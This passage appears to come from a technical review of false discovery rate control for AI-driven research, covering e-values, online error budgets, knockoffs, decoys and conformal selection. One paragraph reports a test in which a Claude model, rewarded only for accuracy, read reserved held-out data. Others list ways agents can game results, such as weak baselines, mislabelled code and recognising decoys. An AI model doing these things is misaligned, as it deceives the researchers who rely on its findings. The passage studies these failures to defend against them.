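The proof requires only that every discovery have an e-value of at least *K*/(α*R*), where *K* is the original number of hypotheses and *R* is the number of discoveries. A researcher can therefore look at the results, cross out effects that are small or already known, and still control the FDR of what remains, provided every remaining e-value meets the threshold with *R* set to the number kept. Benjamini–Hochberg does not allow this filtering. Small errors in the e-values also raise the limit on the FDR only slightly. If their expected values under the null are as high as 1.2, instead of at most 1, the limit rises from 10% to 12%.

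Most existing software produces p-values, which researchers can convert to e-values. A decreasing function turns a p-value into an e-value if its average over all p-values between 0 and 1 is at most 1. Vovk and Wang give the family *e* = κ*p*^(κ−1), whose average is exactly 1 for any κ between 0 and 1. The table applies the version with κ = 0.5, which is *e* = 1/(2√*p*), to the ten p-values from the previous section.

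| Rank | p-value | E-value (κ = 0.5) | E-value required at level 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 15.8 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 7.9 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 4.6 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 3.6 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 3.2 | 20 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 2.8 | 16.7 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 10 |

There are no discoveries, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg found six at this level and even the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction found two. No other value of κ would help, because the best one for the smallest p-value gives an e-value of only 53. With κ = 0.5, a single discovery would need a p-value of 0.000025, compared with 0.01 for the Bonferroni correction.

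Wang and Ramdas recover some of the lost power by using the known null distribution of a converted e-value. In this example, they can multiply every e-value by about 4.5 without losing the guarantee, but that still yields no discoveries. If the tests are positively dependent in the PRDS sense, the factor rises to 6.3 and the procedure makes the same six discoveries again. But under PRDS, Benjamini–Hochberg is already valid without conversion to e-values.

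### When e-values built from the data do better

The weakness comes from the converted e-values, not from the rule. *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) cites a proof that every FDR-controlling procedure is equivalent to e-BH with suitable e-values. In the drug example, 16 wins in 20 pairs gave an e-value of 47 directly, but converting the p-value of 0.006 gives only 6.5. Suppose six of ten drugs have this result and the other four show nothing. To find six drugs at level 0.10, e-BH needs six e-values of at least 16.7, so it finds all six with the direct e-values and none with the converted ones.

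Wang and Ramdas recommend e-values when data arrive in stages, when the dependence between tests is complicated, or when nobody knows how to compute a valid p-value. For example, the standard theory behind p-values fails when researchers test whether a set of measurements comes from three distinct groups or more than three, but they can fit a model to half the data and use it to compute an e-value from the other half. When a good p-value is available and the dependence is mild, converting it to an e-value usually gains nothing.

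In their simulations, an experimenter works through 500 options, about a quarter of them with real effects, and moves on from each once it counts as a discovery or reaches the limit on measurements. With at most ten measurements per option and a target FDR of 5%, e-BH made 47 true discoveries on average and Benjamini–Yekutieli made 38. Benjamini–Hochberg made 49, but it doesn't guarantee FDR control here because each result affects when the next experiment stops. The p-values in this comparison came from e-values, which favors e-BH.

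The choice of bet can matter more than the choice of rule. Wang and Ramdas also tested 496 cryptocurrencies for positive expected returns. With a bet based on putting half the money into a coin and rebalancing every month, e-BH selected 42 coins at the 5% level and Benjamini–Yekutieli selected 15. With a bet based on buying and holding, e-BH selected only 3, while Benjamini–Yekutieli selected 11. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the actual FDR of e-BH is often far below the target, a sign that it misses real effects it could have reported.

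### An error budget for a stream of hypotheses

The e-BH rule still requires a complete list of hypotheses. In online testing, hypotheses arrive one at a time and the researcher decides on each before seeing the next, without knowing how many will follow. The simplest approach, alpha-spending, divides the error level α among all future tests. Test number *t* gets the threshold αγ*ₜ*, where the shares γ₁, γ₂, … add up to at most 1. One choice is γ*ₜ* = 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. At level 0.10, the first threshold is 0.05 and the hundredth is about 0.00001. Alpha-spending controls the family-wise error rate, but an agent that keeps testing will eventually detect almost nothing.

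In 2008 Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed alpha-investing, in which each test uses up part of an error budget and each discovery adds to it. Discoveries add to the budget because a larger set of them can include more false ones at the same false discovery rate. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) explains that testing can continue indefinitely without the significance thresholds shrinking to zero, as long as it keeps producing discoveries.

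LORD++, which Aaditya Ramdas and colleagues introduced in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017), is a widely used rule of this type. It starts with a budget *s*₀ that is smaller than α. The first discovery adds α − *s*₀, and every later discovery adds α. The rule spreads each of these amounts over the tests that follow, using the same shares γ. If the discoveries so far occurred at tests τ₁, τ₂, τ₃ and so on, the threshold for test *t* is

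α*ₜ* = *s*₀γ*ₜ* + (α − *s*₀)γ*ₜ*₋τ₁ + α(γ*ₜ*₋τ₂ + γ*ₜ*₋τ₃ + …).

The sum of the thresholds used so far cannot exceed α times the number of discoveries (or α, if there are none). This sum is a conservative estimate of the expected number of false discoveries, so the estimated proportion of false discoveries stays at or below α.

In the next table, an agent tests the ten hypotheses in an unlucky order, with α = 0.10, *s*₀ = 0.05 and γ*ₜ* = 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)).

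| Test | p-value | Threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.0250 | No |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.0083 | No |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.0042 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.0025 | No |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.0017 | No |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.0012 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.024 | 0.0259 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.012 | 0.0590 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.0714 | No |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.0280 | Yes |

The first five tests yield no discoveries, and the threshold drops to 0.0012. The sixth p-value is just small enough, and the discovery raises the next threshold to 0.05/56 + 0.05/2 = 0.0259. The agent ends with four discoveries. The thresholds add up to 0.227, so the estimated share of false discoveries is 0.227/4, or about 6%.

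The order of testing affects which hypotheses pass and how many. The p-value of 0.024 passes and the smaller one of 0.019 does not, only because the test with 0.024 came right after a discovery. If the agent had tested the hypotheses from the smallest p-value to the largest, it would have made six discoveries, and in the reverse order it would have made none. An agent should therefore test its most plausible ideas first, using a ranking that does not depend on the test data.

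Known facts can inflate this budget, just as they loosen the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds. If an agent alternates new claims with facts that are certain to pass, the threshold for each new claim soon settles at about 0.07 under the settings above. If all the new claims are false, about 7% of them pass, although the FDR of the whole list stays below 10%.

SAFFRON, a later rule, uses less of the error budget than LORD++ when many hypotheses are true. LORD++ deducts each test's threshold from the budget, as if every null were true. With a cutoff of 0.5, for example, SAFFRON deducts nothing when the p-value is at or below 0.5 and twice the test's threshold when it is above. A true null has a p-value above 0.5 at least half the time, so SAFFRON deducts at least as much for it on average as LORD++ does. Real effects seldom have such large p-values, so testing them uses almost none of the budget.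 In the ten-test stream, only the tests with p-values of 0.62 and 0.85 would use any. If nearly all of an agent's hypotheses are false, SAFFRON saves little of the budget.

Both rules control the FDR if the p-values of true nulls are independent of one another and of all other p-values, and if an extra discovery never lowers a later threshold. *e-GAI* (2025) cites a more recent proof that extends this result to PRDS. According to *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025), the rules provide a weaker guarantee, control of the marginal FDR, under the weaker condition that each true null's p-value is valid given everything that happened before it. The marginal FDR is the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries. The two rates are often close, but they can differ widely. If half of all runs produce one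 false discovery and nothing else, and the other half produce 99 true ones, the marginal FDR is 1% and the FDR is 50%.

### Budgets that allow any dependence

For tests that may depend on one another in any way, Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, proposed a rule called e-LOND. If *R*ₜ₋₁ is the number of discoveries before test *t*, the threshold level is

α*ₜ* = αγ*ₜ*(*R*ₜ₋₁ + 1),

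and the hypothesis is a discovery if its e-value is at least 1/α*ₜ*. The proof resembles that of e-BH. A false discovery at test *t* adds at most 1/(*R*ₜ₋₁ + 1) to the false discovery proportion, because the list then has at least *R*ₜ₋₁ + 1 entries. Its e-value *E*ₜ satisfies α*ₜE*ₜ ≥ 1, so its contribution is at most α*ₜE*ₜ/(*R*ₜ₋₁ + 1), which equals αγ*ₜE*ₜ. These terms have expected values of at most αγ*ₜ*, and the shares γ add up to at most 1, so the FDR is at most α at every test.

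At level 0.10, with the same shares as before, the first hypothesis needs an e-value of at least 20 to count as a discovery. The second needs at least 30 if the first was a discovery, and 60 if it was not. The drug with an e-value of 47, if tested second, would therefore pass only if the first hypothesis was a discovery. Because its e-value comes from an e-process, the researchers could recruit another pair before deciding. One more win for the drug would raise its e-value to 76, enough in either case.

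For p-values with unknown dependence, the corresponding rule is r-LOND, which needs a correction that grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. Xu and Ramdas compared the two on simulated streams of 1,000 hypotheses, each with 200 observations, and e-LOND had higher power throughout. LORD\*, a version of LORD that ignores earlier results that might depend on the current one, did better than e-LOND when only nearby tests were related, but worse once each test could depend on the previous 150 to 250. e-LOND has a broader guarantee, but its thresholds keep shrinking, and smaller thresholds require larger e-values. After 99 tests with 19 discoveries, the next e-value must be at least 5,050 to count as a discovery.

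Like the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, e-LOND does not account for an agent testing a pattern on the same data that suggested it. Each hypothesis needs an e-value that is valid given how the agent came to propose it, and the simplest way to get one is to test the hypothesis on fresh data.

Two papers from 2026 increase the power of e-LOND. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026), in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*, extend closed testing for the FDR from fixed lists to streams, partly with language-model agents in mind. e-LOND always gives the second test the second share, γ₂. But if the first hypothesis is a real effect, the second may be the first true null, and it could safely have the larger share γ₁. The closed rule allows this when the evidence for the first effect is strong enough. In the example above, a first e-value of 20 would lower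 the requirement for the second from 30 to 10. The closed rule never makes fewer discoveries than e-LOND if the shares never increase, but the computing time for each decision grows with the square of the number of tests. A second method in the same paper also improves on e-LOND, and its computing time for each decision grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests.

Xu and colleagues also control a stricter error rate, the expected value of the highest false discovery proportion that the list reaches at any time. This protects a user who stops the agent when the list looks most impressive. Ordinary FDR control holds if the user decides in advance to stop at test 50 or test 500, but not necessarily if they decide when to stop after seeing the results. The original e-LOND also controls the stricter rate.

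*SCORE* (Kuang, Gang and Xia, 2026) uses evidence beyond the threshold. With e-LOND, if the threshold is 20, an e-value of 47 has no more effect on later tests than an e-value of 20. SCORE returns some of the budget when an e-value exceeds its threshold. If test *j* has level α*ⱼ* and e-value *eⱼ*, the refund is α*ⱼeⱼ* − 1, up to a maximum of α*ⱼ*. For the first test in the example, α₁ is 0.05, so an e-value of 21 or more earns a full refund, which lowers the threshold for the second test from 30 to 20. Refunds help most when a stream contains both strong and borderline effects, and hardly at all when no e-value reaches its threshold. SCORE requires each e-value to be valid given all earlier data and decisions, which is a stronger condition than e-LOND requires.

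All these rules make one decision per hypothesis. An agent might instead keep gathering evidence on old hypotheses while adding new ones, and report discoveries at any point. *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (de Heide, 2026) shows that reapplying closed testing after each update does not justify reporting at any point, because the set of true nulls on the list at the moment of stopping is random. De Heide's solution requires that adding future hypotheses to a set never reduce the current evidence against that set. It also requires a schedule of arrivals fixed in advance, which an agent that proposes ideas in response to its results doesn't have. The computation can grow exponentially with the number of hypotheses.

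### Software that enforces the budget

An agent may skip the correction, apply it to the wrong p-values or forget some of its tests. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes software that cannot run a test without updating the error budget. Every test has to go through one function, which computes the threshold, determines whether the result is a discovery and updates the budget. The controlling program is written in Haskell, whose compiler checks many properties of a program before it runs, so code that skips one of these steps does not compile.

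The software uses an earlier version of LORD that adds α − *s*₀ to the budget for every discovery, so it is slightly more cautious than LORD++. Sargsyan also wrote a proof in Lean that identifies four sufficient conditions for error control:

1. The p-value of every true null is valid.
2. Each threshold depends only on earlier results.
3. The p-value of every true null is independent of earlier decisions.
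4. The thresholds do not exceed the budget.

The Haskell program guarantees the second condition. For the third, the software reserves separate data for each hypothesis, so no p-value depends on observations that influenced an earlier decision. The Lean proof derives the fourth from the formula for the thresholds, and another computer-checked proof covers rounding errors. The first condition remains an assumption. To support it, the software runs a fixed permutation test, which compares the observed difference between two methods with the differences that arise from randomly swapping their results.

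The Lean proof shows that the rule the software runs controls the marginal FDR. It covers the ordinary FDR only when the thresholds do not depend on earlier discoveries, but that dependence is the main feature of LORD. For the full rule, Sargsyan relies on a conventional proof by Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari. The Lean version also assumes that p-values under the null are exactly uniform, whereas those from a permutation test can be somewhat larger, but not smaller. The conventional theorem allows for larger p-values, so this gap affects only the formal proof.

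In a simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, a fixed threshold of 0.05 gave an FDR of 41% and a power of 64%. With the enforced budget, the FDR was 1.1% and the power 29%. Benjamini–Hochberg at the same 5% target would have a power of about 40% if it could be run on the complete list. The simulated p-values were valid and independent by design, so the simulation tests the accounting but not whether the software produces valid p-values.

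In a case study, the software tested five ideas for improving a program that classifies wines. With a common test based on cross-validation, three ideas had p-values below 0.0001 and passed the LORD thresholds. With the permutation test on separate data, the five p-values were between 0.125 and 1, and none passed. The first test had treated 30 overlapping splits of the data as independent observations. In a check with no real differences, it rejected 37% of true nulls at the 0.05 level, while the permutation test rejected 4.9%. The error budget worked correctly with both tests, but it could not correct the invalid p-values from the first.

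Using separate data for each hypothesis also limits how many hypotheses an agent can test. Splitting a dataset evenly among 100 hypotheses leaves 1% of the data for each, so few real effects will be detectable. On a larger artificial dataset of 6,000 points, the software found all three real improvements among five ideas and reported neither of the other two.

Sargsyan tested whether a model could get around the separation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the location of the reserved data and wrote about 50 programs per condition. When the prompt rewarded only accuracy and told the model to load any data it could find, every working program read the reserved file. None succeeded in a sandbox without the file. With ordinary instructions, no program included code to read the file. The software does not yet run investigations in this sandbox, so the separation still depends on generated code reading only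 the data it receives. The sandbox also can't hide a public dataset that comes with a standard software library.

Other failures can occur even when the software tracks the error budget correctly. A model can compare its method with a deliberately weak baseline, so that a real but meaningless improvement passes a valid test. It can write code that runs without errors but implements a different idea from the one it describes. The software also cannot count tests run outside it. Suppose ten agents investigate the same question, each with its own 5% budget, and every hypothesis is false. The chance that at least one of them reports a discovery can be as high as 40%, and restarting a single agent ten times has the same effect. An error budget limits false discoveries only among the hypotheses that share it, so a laboratory that pools results from several agents needs one budget for all of them.

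## Knockoffs and decoys as a way of counting false discoveries

The methods so far need a valid p-value or e-value for every hypothesis, and sometimes nobody knows how to compute one. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) showed that even a standard test can give invalid p-values. They simulated 500 people with 200 measured variables and used logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, to test a variable that had no effect. Its p-value fell below 0.05 in 17% to 19% of the simulations, and below 0.001 up to 23 times as often as it should have.

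Another way to estimate the number of false discoveries is to use fakes. The researcher pairs each candidate with a fake that has no real effect but otherwise behaves like it, and scores both in the same way. A candidate with no real effect is as likely to score lower than its fake as higher. So if 12 fakes score higher than their candidates by a wide margin, about 12 candidates with no real effect have probably scored higher than their fakes by a similar margin. Statisticians call the fakes knockoffs, and researchers who study proteins call them decoys. Emery, Hasam and colleagues (2019) note in *Multiple competition-based FDR control for peptide detection* that both serve the same purpose.

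### Building the knockoffs

The statisticians Rina Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced the method in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), for linear models with at least as many observations as variables. Candès and colleagues then developed model-X knockoffs, which allow any number of variables and any relationship between the variables and the outcome. However, this version requires the researcher to know the joint distribution of the variables.

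Suppose researchers measure the activity of 500 genes in cancer patients and want to know which genes are associated with relapse. Let *X*₁, *X*₂, … be the gene measurements and *Y* the outcome. The knockoffs must meet two conditions:

1. Swapping any set of genes with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all 1,000 variables unchanged.
2. Once the original measurements are known, the knockoffs add no information about *Y*. This holds automatically if the researchers construct them without looking at *Y*.

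Shuffling each gene's values among the patients would not meet the first condition. Suppose gene A affects relapse and gene B does not, but B tends to be active when A is. Shuffling B removes its correlation with A, so B will usually look more relevant than its shuffled copy. A valid knockoff of B is as strongly correlated with A as B is.

For normally distributed variables, researchers can draw knockoffs from a normal distribution with the same covariances as the originals. Only the covariance between a variable and its own knockoff may differ, and lowering it makes a real effect easier to detect. Strong correlations between variables limit how low it can be. If two genes have a correlation of 0.5, each knockoff can be uncorrelated with its original. If they have a correlation of 0.9 and the construction treats both alike, each knockoff has a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original,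 so even a real effect will be hard to detect.

For other distributions, the researchers can make the knockoffs one at a time. They draw the first from the distribution of *X*₁ given all the other genes, the second from the distribution of *X*₂ given the other genes and the first knockoff, and so on. Candès and colleagues warn that this can be hard to compute, and in practice they settled for knockoffs that match only the means and covariances.

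### From scores to discoveries

The researchers next fit one model to the originals and knockoffs together and measure each variable's importance. The statistic *W*ⱼ is the importance of gene *j* minus that of its knockoff. Almost any model will work, including a neural network, as long as swapping a gene with its knockoff reverses the sign of *W*ⱼ and changes nothing else.

If a gene is null, swapping it with its knockoff does not change the joint distribution of the data, including the outcome. But the swap reverses the sign of *W*ⱼ, so positive and negative values must be equally likely. Candès and colleagues proved that, whatever the sizes of the statistics, the signs for null variables behave like independent coin flips. The number of statistics at or below −*t* is therefore a cautious estimate of the number of null variables at or above *t*. The threshold is the smallest *t* for which

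(1 + number of *W*ⱼ ≤ −*t*) / (number of *W*ⱼ ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*,

and the discoveries are the variables with *W*ⱼ ≥ *t*. This keeps the FDR at or below *q* for any sample size. Without the added 1, the procedure limits only a more lenient error rate, which divides the false discoveries by the number of discoveries plus 1/*q*.

The table lists 14 variables by the size of *W*ⱼ, with *t* set to that size in each row.

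| *W*ⱼ | Number ≥ *t* | Number ≤ −*t* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4.6 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4.0 | 3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3.7 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3.1 | 5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2.8 | 6 | 0 | 0.17 |
| −2.2 | 6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1.9 | 7 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 1.7 | 8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 1 | 0.20 |
| −0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 2 | 0.27 |
| −0.4 | 11 | 3 | 0.36 |

At *q* = 0.2 the threshold is 1.2 and there are ten discoveries. At *q* = 0.1 there are none, although the six statistics largest in magnitude are all positive. The numerator of the ratio is always at least 1, so the ratio cannot fall to 0.1 unless at least ten variables reach the threshold. If exactly ten do, the ratio is 0.1 only if no knockoff beats its original by the threshold or more.

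This minimum is a serious drawback when few effects are real. Suppose six variables have real effects and rank first through sixth. At *q* = 0.1, the procedure makes no discoveries unless the next four variables, all null, also beat their knockoffs, which happens in about one run in 16. In those runs, at least 40% of the discoveries are false. The FDR stays below 10% only because the other runs produce no discoveries. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022) points out that the minimum can block discoveries whose p-values would easily pass the Bonferroni correction.

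Fischer and Sechidis (2025), in *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values*, simulated datasets with three relevant variables and set the false discovery rate level to 0.20. At that level, the standard knockoff procedure must report at least five variables or none, and it reported none in 1,490 of 2,000 runs. Their version uses e-values so that the researcher can change the level after seeing the result. In those 1,490 runs, it reported 3.3 variables on average, at an average level of 0.31. It guarantees instead that the false discovery proportion divided by the chosen level has an expected value of at most 1.

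Researchers who know the distribution of the variables can also avoid the minimum by computing p-values with a conditional randomization test. They redraw one variable many times from its distribution given the others and count how often the redrawn version scores at least as high as the original. This may require refitting the model thousands of times for each variable, whereas knockoffs require a single fit.

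### What a knockoff discovery means

A variable is null in this method if it provides no information about the outcome beyond what the other measured variables provide. A discovery is therefore a conditional association, which may not be causal. If smoking causes relapse but the dataset does not record smoking, a gene that smoking activates can be a correct discovery even if the gene does not affect relapse. Conversely, a gene that causes relapse only by raising the level of a protein is null if the dataset includes that protein's level.

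Agents can easily add derived variables, which cause a further problem. If an agent adds the ratio of gene A to gene B to a dataset containing both, any two of the three variables determine the third. None of them then adds information to the other two, so all three are null. Near-duplicates are almost as bad, because each adds little information to the other.

The method also depends on how well the researcher knows the distribution of the variables. In an experiment that switches off genes at random, the researchers set that distribution themselves. In genetics, they can often estimate it from the DNA records of many people whose disease status is unrecorded. Candès and colleagues found in early simulations that the method tolerated some estimation error, and on data about Crohn's disease it yielded twice as many discoveries as the original analysis. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026),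 an overview of open problems, still includes the question of whether the guarantee holds when the distribution is wrong but the model of the outcome is accurate.

### Reversed peptides as decoys

Proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, arrived at the same idea separately. Researchers cut proteins into short chains of amino acids called peptides, and a mass spectrometer records a spectrum for each peptide it picks out. A half-hour run yields about 18,000 spectra. Software then finds the peptide in a database that best matches each spectrum, but the best match can be wrong. Target–decoy competition estimates how many of the reported peptides are errors. The version for peptides in *A learned score function improves the power of mass spectrometry database search* works roughly as follows:

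1. Create a decoy for each real peptide, or target, by shuffling its amino acids. Reversing them is a common alternative.
2. Score each spectrum against all targets and decoys of about the right mass, and keep the best match.
3. For each peptide, keep only its highest-scoring match.
4. Compare each target with its own decoy and keep whichever scores higher.
5. Find the lowest score at which the number of remaining decoys plus 1, divided by the number of remaining targets, is at most the chosen level. Report the targets at or above that score.

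At a level of 1%, up to nine decoys can score above the threshold alongside 1,000 targets. The list must contain at least 100 discoveries, which is seldom a problem with so many spectra.

The guarantee requires that an incorrect match be equally likely to be a target or a decoy, independently of the other matches. *A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy* (2015) calls the requirement of equal likelihood the equal-chance assumption. Decoys therefore have to look realistic. *A semi-supervised framework for diverse multiple hypothesis testing scenarios* (2024) explains that real peptides usually end in one of a few amino acids, such as lysine or arginine. Decoys keep the same ends because software could otherwise distinguish them from real peptides.

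Specialists disagree about how well this works. The same paper considers the assumption reasonable and cites experiments that support it, but *Bias in False Discovery Rate Estimation in Mass-Spectrometry-Based Peptide Identification* (Danilova, Voronkova and colleagues, 2022) argues that even popular methods often violate it. Many programs also train a machine-learning classifier to re-rank the matches. *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis* (Wen, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) audited such software using peptides known to be absent, and warns that this practice can compromise error control.

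Using several decoys per candidate lowers the minimum number of discoveries. With four decoys, a useless candidate beats all of them one time in five, so every four decoy wins correspond to one false discovery. At a target false discovery rate of 0.1, the minimum drops from ten to three. Emery and colleagues used such methods to detect up to 50% more peptides at low error rates.

### Decoys an agent cannot recognize

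The most promising way to apply this to an AI system is to add knockoff columns to the dataset before the system sees it. In the relapse example, the agent would receive 500 genes and their 500 knockoffs as 1,000 columns, in random order and with meaningless names. It could run any analysis before submitting one list of columns. Suppose the list contains 38 genes and two knockoffs, and no gene appears with its own knockoff. The ratio is (1 + 2)/38, or 7.9%, so the 38 genes count as discoveries at *q* = 0.1. With 37 genes and three knockoffs, the ratio would be 10.8% and none of the genes would count.

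The agent may choose its analyses after seeing earlier results, because Candès and colleagues allow any adaptation to the data that does not distinguish originals from knockoffs. Ordinary p-values do not allow such adaptation. But the agent can't try again after learning which columns were knockoffs. The guarantee covers only claims that single columns matter, not claims about interactions or the direction of an effect.

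If the agent can recognize the decoys, the count is wrong. For example, if false candidates beat their decoys 80% of the time instead of 50%, there are four false discoveries for every decoy that wins, so a list with an estimated 10% of false discoveries really has about 40%. An agent may only need to print a few rows to recognize the decoys, because gene activity data often consist of whole numbers with many zeros, whereas knockoffs from a normal distribution contain decimals and negative values. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026), an agent learned from a file name left in the header of a compressed file that two genes had been swapped. Zhang and Li then passed every file, edited or not, through the same program.

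Decoys must also be included in the search from the start. If an agent picks the 20 strongest of 5,000 patterns and someone then shuffles the data to create 20 decoys, the agent's patterns will score higher than the decoys even if all 20 are false, because only the agent's patterns were selected for strength.

### Why memory gives decoys away

Meaningful names create a harder problem. A decoy might replace a famous gene in a hypothesis with an obscure one whose activity has a similar distribution. A language model trained on thousands of papers linking the famous gene to cancer will probably still rate the original hypothesis higher, whether or not that gene affects relapse in these patients.

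Zhang and Li measured how often such knowledge overrides the data. They gave agents multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, then removed or reversed the evidence in the data files. In one run, they deleted the gene that identifies a cell type, and the agent noted that the gene was missing but chose it anyway. On ten questions about genes, agents running Claude models answered 87% correctly with no data, and followed reversed evidence in only 58% of runs. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless identifiers, accuracy without data fell to 27%, near chance, and the agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs. Renaming also removes other cues, so memory may not explain the whole change. But an agent that ignores the data this often cannot give a named gene and its decoy an equal chance.

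Hiding names reduced a language model's accuracy by 40 percentage points in *GenoMorph* (2026), a study of reasoning about genetic disease. Names should be hidden for both originals and decoys or for neither, because renaming alone can lower a model's score. *ALIAS* (2026), which tests how well models write formal software specifications, found that renaming lowered one model's score by 4.9 points even on tasks it had never seen.

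Knockoffs allow some use of background knowledge. Researchers can give a model the real gene names, have it rate how plausible each gene is, and multiply *W*ⱼ by that rating. This moves plausible genes up the ranking without affecting whether a gene scores higher than its knockoff, so the signs for null genes remain coin flips. As with weights for p-values, the ratings must not come from a model trained on results from the same dataset.

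A realistic decoy may also be true. *PepBenchmark* (2026) describes this trade-off in machine learning on peptides. If the negative examples are random sequences, a model may learn only to tell real peptides from random ones. If they are peptides with some other known activity, a few may also have the activity of interest. For hypotheses, true decoys are the safer mistake. They win too often, which makes the estimate of false discoveries too high and reduces power, whereas unrealistic decoys let false discoveries through.

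### Early uses with language models

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied model-X knockoffs to features inside a small language model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features that people may be able to interpret. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active for an association with the sentiment of film reviews and selected 129 at *q* = 0.1. The guarantee is only approximate, because the knockoffs came from a normal distribution and the features are far from normal. For example, one of the three highest-ranked features was active on just 5% of the sentences. Some of the 75% of features that were not selected may have missed the threshold because the test lacked power, although Enkhbayar concludes that they are noise.

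*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) comes closer to testing hypotheses that an AI system might propose. Its procedure, JANUS, checks whether properties of the questions explain a language model's errors, for example whether the model fails more often on long questions. Each question is labeled yes or no for each property, and the decoys are made by shuffling these labels among the questions. A pattern must pass a threshold based on the decoys and then show a difference of at least ten percentage points on separate questions.

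On 160 questions with a built-in difficulty, the decoy threshold selected the same six patterns as Benjamini–Hochberg at level 0.10. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that every pattern was false, the decoy threshold selected at least one pattern in 10% to 23% of runs, compared with 5% to 7% for Benjamini–Hochberg. The check on separate questions reduced these figures to between 3% and 9% for JANUS and less than 2% for Benjamini–Hochberg. JANUS does not add 1 to the decoy count, so it estimates zero false patterns when no decoy passes. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut the worst rate from 23% to 10%. Repantis and colleagues do not claim to control the FDR. When valid p-values are available, as they were here, decoys seem to offer no advantage.

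Decoys can also help check an agent's written report. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that traces numbers in AI-written papers to the experiments that produced them. It uses nearby false numbers as decoys to judge whether a match could be a coincidence. Human reviewers confirmed 78 of the 85 claims it certified. This precision was measured on one benchmark and is not guaranteed, and a correctly traced number can still come from a bad experiment.

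No published method seems to provide decoys for free-form hypotheses with a proven limit on false discoveries. For example, there is no distribution from which to draw a decoy for the claim that mobile pieces of bacterial DNA spread by using viral tails. A model could write a false alternative, but nobody could show that, if the original were also false, the two would be equally likely to score higher. Scientists would first have to translate the claim into statements about measured variables, for which they can construct knockoffs.

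## Conformal selection of candidates from a model's scores

Knockoffs work for measured variables, but a ranked candidate, such as a molecule that a model predicts will block a virus, has only a score until someone tests it. A laboratory with 1,000 candidates and time to test 50 needs to know how far down the ranking it can go before too many of the selected candidates fail. Its records can help because they usually include many candidates that looked promising but failed. Conformal selection uses these known failures much like decoys.

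### From scores to a list

Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train a model on part of the past results, then leave it unchanged.
2. Use it to score the new candidates and the remaining past ones, which form the calibration set.
3. Give each new candidate a conformal p-value, (1 + number of calibration failures that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1), where *n* is the size of the calibration set, successes included.
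4. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to these p-values.

The null hypothesis for each candidate is that it would fail if tested. If the calibration set has 999 candidates, and seven of its failures score at least as high as a new molecule, that molecule's p-value is 8/1,000, or 0.008.

The last step amounts to estimating the share of failures above each possible cutoff. If *S* of the *m* new candidates and *F* of the calibration failures score at or above the cutoff, the estimate is

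*m*/(*n* + 1) × (1 + *F*)/*S*.

With 999 calibration candidates and 1,000 new ones, this reduces to (1 + *F*)/*S*, the same ratio as for knockoffs. The table shows the ratio at five cutoffs.

| Score cutoff | New candidates at or above | Calibration failures at or above | Estimated share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 12 | 1 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 31 | 2 | 10% |
| 0.85 | 52 | 5 | 12% |
| 0.80 | 84 | 7 | 10% |
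| 0.75 | 120 | 14 | 13% |

At level 0.10, the lowest of these cutoffs that qualifies is 0.80 (8/84 is 9.5%), so the laboratory would test 84 molecules.

The guarantee requires the calibration candidates and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Candidates sampled at random from a fixed library of compounds satisfy this. In a group made up of one new candidate and the *n* calibration candidates, the new one can be a failure with a p-value of at most *k*/(*n* + 1) only if it is among the group's *k* highest-scoring failures. Exchangeability means that each member of the group is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of this is at most *k*/(*n* + 1).

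This argument holds regardless of the model's quality. Even with a useless model, the FDR stays below the chosen level, although there are seldom enough small p-values to select anything. The p-values depend on one another because they share a calibration set, and a set with few high-scoring failures lowers them all. Jin and Candès used a form of positive dependence close to PRDS to prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR.

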